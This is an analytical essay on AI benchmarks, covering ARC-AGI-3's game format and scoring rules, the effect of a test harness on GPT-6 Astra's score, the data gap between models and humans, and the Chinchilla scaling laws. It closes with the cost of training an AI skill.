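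The evidence is thinnest for physical work, which Nilsson and the charter both include. The index has no physical tasks, and GDPval covers only occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. On RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test, Anthropic reports 64.9% for Fable 5.2, up from 27.6% for the previous model. But the robots are simulated, so the test may leave out problems that real robots face, such as a wet floor or a worn-out gripper. Apart from driverless taxis in some cities, few machines that run on modern AI do a whole manual job unaided. If physical work accounted for half of all pay, a system that did every desk job perfectly would still not do most economically valuable work.

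## How few examples AI needs on unfamiliar tasks

AI has come much further on tests of learning than on tests of paid work, and much of the progress came in 2026. The main evidence is the ARC series. Each puzzle in the original version, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every enclosed space with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, but GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes. Faisal's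 *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% and the best in 2026 scored 91.25%. The average person scores about 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

Some of this progress probably came from practice. A model can generate new puzzles, solve them, check its answers and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating the process millions of times. It has then trained on puzzles similar to most of those a test could contain, so it hardly needs to learn from the test's examples. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation believes this happened with both sets of puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. The foundation designed its next test to be harder to prepare for.

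### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 short games. The player sees a coloured grid and has up to five keys and an undo button. In some games, the player can also click any cell. The player is not told what the keys do or how to win. Like the puzzles, the games contain no words or familiar symbols, and they avoid conventions such as green for "go".

The foundation wanted to test four abilities: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. In an imaginary game of this kind, a player presses each key and finds that one moves a small square (exploration). After a few more moves, the player learns that the square can push blocks but cannot cross red lines (modelling). The player then notices an outline shaped like one of the blocks and guesses that the block belongs there (goal-setting). Finally, the player works out a route that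 gets the block into the outline without trapping it against a wall (planning and execution).

The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what players learned in the earlier ones. Luck rarely helps after the first level, because the designers allowed random moves to succeed at most once in 10,000 attempts.

About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt of up to 30 minutes, and the foundation kept only games that at least two people finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on that standard, and does not mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 of them (42%) solved the whole game. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did. Some of those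 who failed may have given up, since half of all unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes.

### The scoring rule

A level's score depends on how many moves the AI needed compared with people:

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here *a* is the number of moves the AI made and *h* is the human baseline. Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error heavily. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level. One that needs ten times as many would get 1%, but the foundation stops a run when the AI has made five times as many moves as the baseline on a level.

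Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose an AI plays such a game as follows:

| Level | Human baseline | AI's moves | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 (capped from 1.56) | 2 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.56 |
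| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.61, and the weights to 15, so the AI scores 44% for the game. A further rule limits the game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15, or 67%. The overall result is the average across all games. (The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132% for a level, but the paper's text and the foundation's announcement of the rule both give 115%.)

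In April 2026 the foundation changed this rule's baseline from the second-best player's number of moves on each level to the median among players who finished the level, because one lucky choice early in a level could make the second-best count almost impossible to match. It also raised the cap from 100% to 115% so that one poor level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. An AI can therefore score 100% overall without matching the median player on every level.

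ARC Prize put the effect of both changes at about half a percentage point, but it could be much larger for a strong player. If the second-best person finishes a level in 40 moves and the median person in 60, an AI that takes 50 moves gets 64% under the old rule and the maximum of 115% under the new one. But the median leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level, so it doesn't quite represent an ordinary person. On late levels it covers only the people who were good enough, or patient enough, to get that far.

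At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5%. Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's models scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. Finishing only the first level of a ten-level game at the baseline earns 1.8%, and more in shorter games. So in most games these models must have either failed the easy first level or needed far more moves than people did to finish it.

### GPT-6 Astra

In early July, the best verified score was still only 7.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%. On 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the foundation reported that Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

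Astra also learned from less experience than people did. At its highest reasoning setting, with the second harness, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from a run that scored 98.6%, slightly below the 99.9% reported in headlines.

ARC Prize found that the leading models of 2026 tend either to miss how a game works or to grasp it and then play about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected that even when AI could finish the games, it would need many more moves than people to find out how they worked, and that action efficiency would continue to separate the two. This was a reasonable guess in 2025, when the winner of a preview competition, which scored 12.58%, used a small network to predict which moves would change the screen and explored as many of them as it could.

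Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. The model invented a shorthand for each game, which recorded where things were, what each control did and what it planned to do next. A player who has written down the rules like this can work out the next ten moves before making any of them. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The 8 and the 10 are colours, and the plan lists, in order, the changes Astra intended to make to the mechanisms of those colours. Another note gives the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. Other models had kept similar notes, but the foundation thought Astra's were unusually precise and dense.

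Astra was still about nine times as expensive as people. Its run at the highest setting cost about $315 for each of the 55 hidden games. At $12.78 an attempt plus a $5 bonus for each success, people would cost about $35 per finished game if they finished 42% of the games, as they did with the public ones. The true ratio may be lower because the hidden games are harder than the public ones.

### What the harness contributed

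Astra's two scores differ by 37 points, although the model was the same. Constantin (2026) concludes that Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model. Her best evidence is the foundation's results at different reasoning settings.

| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, reasoning preserved | Cost, standard harness | Cost, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
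| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the second harness with reasoning off than in the standard one with maximum reasoning. Constantin also points out that many reports, including one by her own publication, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

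OpenAI had complained about that harness in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

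Chollet largely accepted the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he replied by ruling out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allowing general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons unfair, but found them acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both scores.

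Constantin is right that the comparison is misleading, but her title goes too far. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With preserved reasoning, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra 99.9% on the hidden ones. Astra did much better than Sol by either measure, and the harness that preserves reasoning contains no hints about the games. It is also closer to the conditions in the test centre, where players could remember their earlier moves.

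The standard harness also measures how well a model decides what to write down for later, a skill workers need when they hand over to a colleague at the end of a shift. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, which Astra could not do reliably. Oddly, Astra did better with this harness when it used no reasoning than when it used a little, possibly because the harness keeps whatever the model writes in its visible reply. A model with no private reasoning may do more of its thinking in the reply, where it remains available for the next move.

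*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a specially built harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. In July, models that did poorly without the harness scored about 99% on the public games with it. But Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with a second model or setting and kept the better result. The harness also gave the models a method that is a large part of what the test is supposed to measure.

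Such gains may also fail to carry over to new games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on the others. In a variant of one game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another the score stayed at 0%.

By December 2026 the leading models did better with both kinds of harness. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its developer's settings and 70.3% with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8% respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%, so the gap that Constantin criticised may close without any change to the rules.

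### What earlier training contributed

Astra must have benefited from pretraining on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The games require no facts about the world, but it helps to know how to keep track of a changing situation and search through possible plans. In a separate experiment, the foundation let Astra write and run code, and Astra wrote a small set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for the rules of combat, one for the guards' patrols, and one to check its predictions against the screen. Few of the people in the test centre could have written such programs, and none of them had a computer for doing so.

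General skills of this kind are fair in a test of how quickly a player picks up something new, since people bring their own. Practice on similar games would be a more serious problem. The foundation deliberately made the hidden games, which Astra's scores come from, different from the public ones. But in the five months between the test's release and Astra's, a company could have had a model write thousands of games in the same format and trained on them, much as the foundation suspects happened with the puzzles. ARC Prize's analysis doesn't establish how much of this practice Astra had. If it had a great deal, its few moves in each new game would understate the experience it needed, just as a chess master's quick grasp of a new position doesn't show how long it took to become a master.

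In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models could automate a field only if they already had enough knowledge of it and could get exact feedback on their answers, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way. Astra's result is strong evidence against this claim if the games were new to it, but the claim could still be true if Astra had trained on thousands of very similar games.

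The entries in the foundation's competition show how much preparation for one kind of test can achieve. These systems have to run offline on limited hardware, so they cannot use models like Astra. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with a freely available model and a single graphics card. It tries a few moves at a time to test its guesses, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. It doesn't train on the test games, so everything it learns about them goes into its context and its files. But Frieder attributes the score to many software and training choices made with these tests in mind, so much of the credit belongs to the person who made them.

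### Learning a game from scratch

Some programs learn games with no pretraining. The standard test for them, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 moves in each of 26 old video games, which is about two hours of play. The usual human comparison is a professional games tester who has also practised each game for about two hours. On the median game, EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, beats random play by about 1.3 times as many points as the tester does.

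The program starts each game with an untrained network. As it plays, one part of the network learns to compress the screen into a list of numbers, and another learns to predict how that list will change after each possible move and whether points will follow. A third part learns which moves look promising and how many points to expect. Before moving, the program uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. As the network improves, the program also goes back over stored games to work out what it should have done.

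The result is remarkable because the human tester already knows that balls bounce and ladders are for climbing, while the program has to learn all of this from the screen. It weakens the common claim that neural networks always need far more experience than people. However, the test was limited to games that existing programs could already learn, and most of them give points often. The program also learns each game separately, so being good at one does not help it with the next.

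EfficientZero V2 would probably do badly on ARC-AGI-3. The levels give no points before they are completed, and random moves almost never complete a level, so the program would have hardly any successes to learn from. Its 100,000 moves would also be far too many, since the median person may finish a level in a few dozen. Astra can manage with so few moves because it starts with ideas about what a player might have to do in a game.

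Small networks have also learned to solve some ARC puzzles without pretraining on text. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the roughly one thousand puzzles in the set, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44% of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% in ARC-AGI-2. By December 2026, another small network trained from scratch had scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal. This kind of reasoning therefore does not require pretraining, though the highest-scoring systems still rely on it.

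### Small, predictable worlds

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are more predictable than most of life. If a key moves a block left once, it will do so every time in the same situation, so one press is enough to learn what it does there. A doctor testing whether a new drug cures 60% of patients, when the old one cures 50%, needs results from about 200 patients to be reasonably sure, and being clever does not reduce that number much. When results vary like this, learning efficiently depends on choosing what to test, noticing flukes and knowing when to stop, and the games measure little of these skills. The games also have definite endings and an undo button, and most take people only a few minutes.

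ARC Prize gives similar reasons for not treating Astra's score as proof of AGI. Its definition covers any skill a person can acquire, and no single family of games could establish that. Its position is therefore consistent with its April 2026 statement that "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human". The foundation keeps looking for things that people learn easily and AI does not, and builds tests from them. The series of tests would end when nobody could find any more such things.

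The next test may depart from that approach. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, and Faisal says it is meant to focus on tasks that require new ideas. If ordinary people cannot do these tasks, a machine's failure would not show that it learns less efficiently than they do. If they can, the first day's scores will be the most informative, because people can play an unfamiliar game without months of preparation and developers will not yet have had a chance to prepare their models for the test.

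## Why AI training uses far more data than a human life

GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put numbers on the difference in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay of June 2026. A person who hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour meets roughly 200 million by adulthood. Patel puts the training data of the leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the person's total, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. (Converting the person's words into tokens would lower both ratios by a quarter.)

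Other estimates vary widely. Patel rounds the gap up to nearly a millionfold. Flapping Airplanes, a start-up that wants to build AI that needs less data, estimates a gap of 100,000 to 1,000,000 times, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has put it at about a thousandfold. One can reach a figure like Dean's by comparing 10 trillion tokens of training data with 10 billion tokens of human experience of every kind, instead of with 200 million words.

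None of these ratios quite measures sample efficiency, because people and models don't learn the same things. A leading model learns dozens of languages and a good deal of law, medicine and programming, and nobody knows how much text it would need to learn only what one adult knows. The ratio also depends on how much data companies choose to use. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023) put GPT-3's training data at 500 billion tokens, 2,500 times a person's 200 million words. The ratio has grown at least twentyfold since then, but this doesn't mean models have become worse learners.

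### Children and models with similar amounts of language

A fairer comparison gives a model about as much language as a child gets. By the age of three, a child has heard at most 30 to 40 million words. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) trained small models on up to 24 million words of speech to children. He compared them with 1,841 toddlers, whose parents reported which words the children could say in English, Norwegian or Japanese.

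In the simplest theory of word learning, a child starts to say a word after hearing it a certain number of times. Frank's model allows later hearings to count for more. In the model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to *t*^κ, where *t* is the child's age and κ is 1 if every hearing counts equally. His estimates of κ for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, while κ for the language models was about 1. Between the ages of 24 and 30 months, a child's total experience grows by a quarter. If κ were 1, the odds of saying a particular word would also grow by a quarter, but at 10.6 they grow more than tenfold.

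Children therefore seem to get better at learning words as they go, while the models do not. Frank suggests that this explains part of the data gap. Older toddlers have better memories and process speech faster, and they can use words they know to work out new ones. However, his evidence comes from fitting curves rather than an experiment, and some of the acceleration may reflect children getting better at speaking. The models were versions of GPT-2, a design from 2019, so larger modern networks might behave differently.

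More varied speech doesn't seem to be enough to close the gap. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports that, for a fixed amount of data, mixing speech from more children's homes improved a model's predictions more clearly than its grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026), which also covers models trained on individual children's language, attributes the gap to likely causes including network design, training methods and the data itself.

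### What evolution could have supplied

Perhaps comparing AI training with a human lifetime is unfair because evolution had already trained the brain. A newborn would then resemble a pretrained network, and counting only the data received after birth would leave out most of its training data.

This cannot be literally true, because the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a trained network's parameters. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can store two bits each, or about 0.75 gigabytes in total. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which would be right if each pair stored a byte.) Patel guesses that the leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is nearly 7,000 times what the genome can hold, and only part of the genome concerns the brain.

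But the genome could contain a good recipe for learning. It might specify how connections between brain cells change with experience, and which drives, such as hunger, curiosity and the wish for company, guide a child's attention. Patel notes that the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone considers the drives the more important of the two. There is some evidence from AI that drives help. Agent57, a program from DeepMind, received rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations as well as for scoring points. It beat the standard human score on all the games in a set of 57 Atari games, including some where points are so rare that earlier programs learned almost nothing. But it needed far more play than the human testers did, so curiosity alone doesn't produce human sample efficiency.

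Patel adds that a head start from evolution would not explain why models need so much data for each new skill after pretraining. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for a single skill, and reinforcement learning may have a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This is a good argument about lasting skills gained from further training, but it leaves out what models can do in use, where they can often follow an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example. The amount companies spend on data also doesn't show how little data would have been enough.

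### Sights, sounds and touch

People learn from much more than words. Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated from recordings of guinea-pig retinas that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A twelve-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds, so one eye has sent about 2,000 trillion bits. A training set of 40 trillion tokens contains about 160 trillion bits, if each token carries four bits. By this count, the child has received more than ten times as much data as the model.

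Patel instead converts all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood into tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, still far less than a model's training data. The two estimates differ so much because there is no agreed way to convert what someone sees into tokens. Much of what a person sees is also repetitive. A child, for example, sees the same kitchen every morning.

Vision supplies nearly all the sensory information that reaches the brain, but people born blind are as intelligent as everyone else, except at tasks that require sight. The same is true of deaf people, and Patel points out that those who rely on signing and reading may also take in far fewer than 200 million words. Since people can lose most of their sensory data and still learn well, the huge quantity of it seems unlikely to be the main reason they learn well.

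This does not show that a mind could do without senses altogether, because people who are both deaf and blind still explore the world by touch. But Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that training AI on data from robots has so far brought no improvement on tasks outside robotics. Robots, however, have benefited from models pretrained on text.

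### What people already know

An adult who tries a new video game assumes that spikes are dangerous and keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much this prior knowledge helps by removing familiar cues from a simple platform game. In one version they replaced objects with plain blocks, and in another they turned the game on its side so that gravity pulled the wrong way. Most of these changes slowed people down. When the researchers hid the main cues about objects together, players took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2, and they explored almost at random.

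A program that learned by trial and reward was largely unaffected when the researchers removed the meanings of objects, because it had never known them. So comparing a person with an untrained network on an ordinary game mostly measures what each knew beforehand. This explains a good deal of the gap on individual tasks, but not how people acquired their knowledge from so little language.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain's methods might apply to AI, accepts that a teenager's driving lessons build on years of other experience, but he argues that this isn't the whole explanation. If it were, he says, a company could give a general learning program the equivalent of eighteen years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. This would be much easier than what the makers of self-driving cars have done, so somebody would already have done it if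 anyone knew how.

Byrnes's argument is persuasive about current methods, but the limited memory of a car's computer may also be part of why self-driving software needs more practice than a person. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells. If each synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is about 3,000 times as large as the largest model that would fit in the car. A model that small might need much more practice even with the right algorithm.

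### Practice in imagination

People can also imagine the result of an action without trying it. Programs can do this too, as EfficientZero did with Atari games. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's Dreamer 4 (2025) does the same in Minecraft, where players dig, build and make tools in a large three-dimensional world.

Dreamer 4 first learned to predict how the screen would change from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing. It then practised inside its own predictions, without playing the real game during training. It was the first program to learn from recordings alone how to obtain diamonds, which takes a long series of steps. Earlier programs that imitated human players did worse with a hundred times as much data. With the players' keystrokes for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, Dreamer 4 still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions.

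This is a large improvement, but 2,500 hours is still more than a year of full-time play. Self-driving cars are another reason to doubt that imagined practice is the whole answer, because Waymo and Tesla already train their systems in learned simulations and still use far more driving data than a person does. For language models, developers mostly use reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where running the code takes less compute than predicting what it would do. Imagined practice should help more when real attempts are slow or expensive, as long as the model's predictions are accurate.

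### A bigger network needs less data

Larger networks usually learn more from the same text. A brain with 100 trillion synapses would be about twenty times as large as a model with 5 trillion parameters, if synapses and parameters were equivalent. The best-known way to estimate how much data that would save is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

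loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

The loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the error from the network's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. Researchers estimate *A*, *B*, α and β from many training runs.

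The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger network and more data. At the best balance, making the network 1% larger and the data 1% smaller leaves the loss unchanged. This requires α*A*/*N*^α to equal β*B*/*D*^β, so the network term, *A*/*N*^α, is β/α times the data term, *B*/*D*^β.

Now suppose the developer can use unlimited parameters but wants the same loss as before. The network term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1 + β/α times its original size. Because that term is proportional to 1/*D*^β, the developer can divide the amount of data by

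(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original exponents, this is about 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, and corrected the exponents. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues made another estimate, assuming the two exponents were equal.

| Estimate | α | β | Data saving with unlimited parameters |
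|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |

Patel puts the reduction in data at about tenfold and concludes that size can't explain the gap. He is right if the law holds. With unlimited parameters, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens could do as well with 1.4 trillion, still 7,000 times what a person encounters. With twenty times as many parameters, as in the comparison with the brain, the reduction is only about fourfold.

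The saving is larger for models that developers deliberately keep small. These models are cheaper to run, so companies often train them on far more text than is optimal under the scaling law. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens, the corrected formula implies that unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 175. The model would still need about 90 billion tokens, more than 450 times a person's total.

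### Whether the law applies to brains

A person's 200 million words amount to two words for every million synapses. The Chinchilla law comes from networks with a much more even balance between training data and parameters. In the data that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed, the law fitted badly for the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, which they left out of their main estimate. Even these runs had up to about 0.4 tokens per parameter. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also shows that the law's predictions get worse as researchers extrapolate it to runs that use more computing.

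One problem with the Chinchilla law is that it adds the error from limited network size and the error from limited data separately, so it predicts that extra data helps small and large networks equally. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that extra data helped larger networks more. They trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens, repeating the text many times. A law that linked size and data predicted their results much better than the Chinchilla law did.

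Researchers at Meta reached a similar conclusion with ordinary amounts of data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, raise the sum of the two errors to a power *k*:

loss = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^*k*

This reduced prediction errors most where size and data were badly out of balance, as they would be for a brain. But there is still a limit to how much data a larger network can save. Two networks with the same sum still have the same loss, so the data saving is still (1 + β/α)^(1/β), with new estimates of the exponents that could change it a great deal. If both exponents were 0.2, for example, unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of 32 rather than 7.

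More fundamentally, all these laws describe particular ways of training particular networks. A different learning method could have different exponents, and Hoffmann and colleagues urged developers to look for methods that raise them. They say the best β that theory guarantees for standard training methods is 0.5. If someone raised β from 0.366 to 0.5 without changing *B*, about 3 billion tokens would reduce the data error as much as 10 trillion do now, which is about 3,000 times less data. *B* would probably change too, so this only illustrates how much the learning method matters. The brain may well use a better method. It also replays memories and chooses what to pay attention to, whereas the Chinchilla experiments went through a fixed set of text once.

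### Is a new kind of algorithm missing?

Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve from current models, so making the models larger will not give them human sample efficiency. Byrnes agrees that current methods lack something important, but he expects the missing algorithm to need much less computing as well as less data. He guesses that someone could train a human-level AI from scratch on a single gaming graphics card. He bases this mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, and only partly on how little data people need.

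A defender of current methods argued in a 2026 reply to Byrnes that the gap is much smaller than it looks. On this view, the largest ratios come from comparing educated people with untrained networks, or large brains with small models. Familiar techniques, including learned models of the world, replayed experience, artificial training data and continual learning, could close most of the remaining gap. Most of these techniques save data by using more computing, so the human ability to learn from few examples would be no reason to expect human-level AI on a gaming graphics card.

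The defender is right that many of the largest ratios come from unfair comparisons, and that saving data usually takes more computing. Patel has the better case on language. Priors explain why an adult learns a new game quickly, but a child's language is part of what needs explaining. Size accounts for perhaps a factor of 7 out of 50,000 if the Chinchilla law holds, and it is hard to know how much the senses contribute, since blind and deaf people learn so well.

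All three accept that current models train on far more language than people do, and that making them larger without changing how they learn would not make them learn like people. They disagree about how new the missing parts have to be. Driving would be a good test. The defender gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience and some standard additions, could learn to drive as well as a person. If it could, the case for a completely new kind of algorithm would be much weaker. Whether AI needs human sample efficiency to do most jobs is a separate question, since a company can afford to train a model very inefficiently if it can then sell millions of copies.

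### Getting more from the same text

Developers have had little reason to use less data, because using more text was usually cheaper than learning more from each page. This is changing. Each year, the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%, while the computing used for pretraining grows about fourfold, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

The simplest way to save data is to use it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as fresh text, but further passes soon brought little benefit, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). With too many passes, a network overfits, meaning it memorises details of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

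Kim and colleagues looked for ways around this with a training set of 200 million tokens, about as much language as a person meets by adulthood, and no limit on computing. Two methods worked well. The first was weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's parameters towards zero so that it retains only patterns that recur often enough to offset the shrinking. Their largest models needed about thirty times the usual amount of weight decay. The second was to train several networks separately and average their predictions, because each network picks up somewhat different patterns. Extrapolating from smaller runs, they estimated that with both methods, and with the number and size of the networks growing without limit, 200 million tokens would be as effective as about a billion (5.17 times as many) under the standard approach.

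Running such a collection of networks would take a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues trained a single small network to imitate eight of them and kept 83% of the benefit. They also tried similar methods when teaching mathematics to a pretrained model, and got better results with 4 billion tokens than the usual method had with 73 billion. This larger saving in data fits the idea that a learner with good priors needs less new data, though much of the 73 billion may also have been redundant.

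In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that a group of networks with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, performed as well as a standard model would with a billion. Also in 2026, Xu and colleagues found a smaller improvement from hiding random words in some of the training text, which makes it harder for a network to rely on memorised details. They estimated that this had the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much data, beyond the gain from strong weight decay.

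These savings overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total. If a tenfold saving also held for models trained on trillions of tokens, it would reduce the 50,000-fold gap to 5,000-fold. Kim and colleagues expect their savings to persist with more data, but the experiments so far have used at most a few billion tokens.

Artificial data is another option. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network on patterns from simple grid worlds before training it on any language. Each world followed a different hidden rule, which the network had to infer from the data so far. It then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a network that started from scratch. Training on 160 million tokens of these meaningless patterns prepared it better than training on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The network had apparently learned something about how to learn, which is also one of Frank's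 explanations for why toddlers speed up.

Yang and colleagues (2025) used a model to write new documents related to ones already in its training set. On question-answering tests, training on these documents produced up to about 60% of the improvement that came from having twenty times as much real text. But Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that artificial text can teach a model the form of a summary, for example, but can't supply new facts to summarise. Those facts still have to come from people. A model meant to know the side effects of every approved drug will need to read about them, however efficiently it learns.

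Investors are now funding more radical attempts. Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million and may replace gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters. Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, has founded a competitor called Core Automation. Their interest in new learning methods makes sense if Patel is right that even a network of unlimited size would need far more text than a child hears.

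## Whether AI can do most jobs without learning as efficiently as people

A developer can spend a very large sum teaching a model one skill and still make money, because every customer can then use the result. If that works for enough skills, AI could replace most paid work long before it learned as efficiently as people do. The argument has four steps:

1. Most paid work consists of tasks that many other people also do.
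2. Developers can collect or create enough training data to teach a model any task that common.
3. A developer pays for the training once and can copy the result to every user at little cost.
4. So a model that needs thousands of times as much practice as a person can still do most jobs, and do them more cheaply.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel describes this as the AI companies' bet on office work, and he accepts much of it. He imagines a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train that person, who would be old before finishing and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can read the same code quickly and then work on millions of projects at once.

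### What a skill costs per use

The training cost per use depends heavily on how often a skill is used. For example, if a skill cost $1 billion to train and was used a billion times, training would add $1 to the cost of each use, compared with $5,000 for a skill that cost $1 million but that a single firm used 200 times.

Let *F* be the cost of training the skill, *N* the number of uses, *c* the cost of running the model and checking its work each time, and *w* the cost of having a person do the task. AI is cheaper when

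*F*/*N* + *c* < *w*

which means that the number of uses has to exceed

*N* = *F* ÷ (*w* − *c*)

If the model costs as much to run and check as the person costs to employ, using it saves no money, however many tasks it does. The table is based on a cost of $50 per task for a person and $10 for the model.

| | Skill with a worldwide market | Skill that one firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $1 billion | $1 million |
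| Uses | 1 billion | 200 |
| Training cost per use | $1 | $5,000 |
| Total cost per use, AI | $11 | $5,010 |
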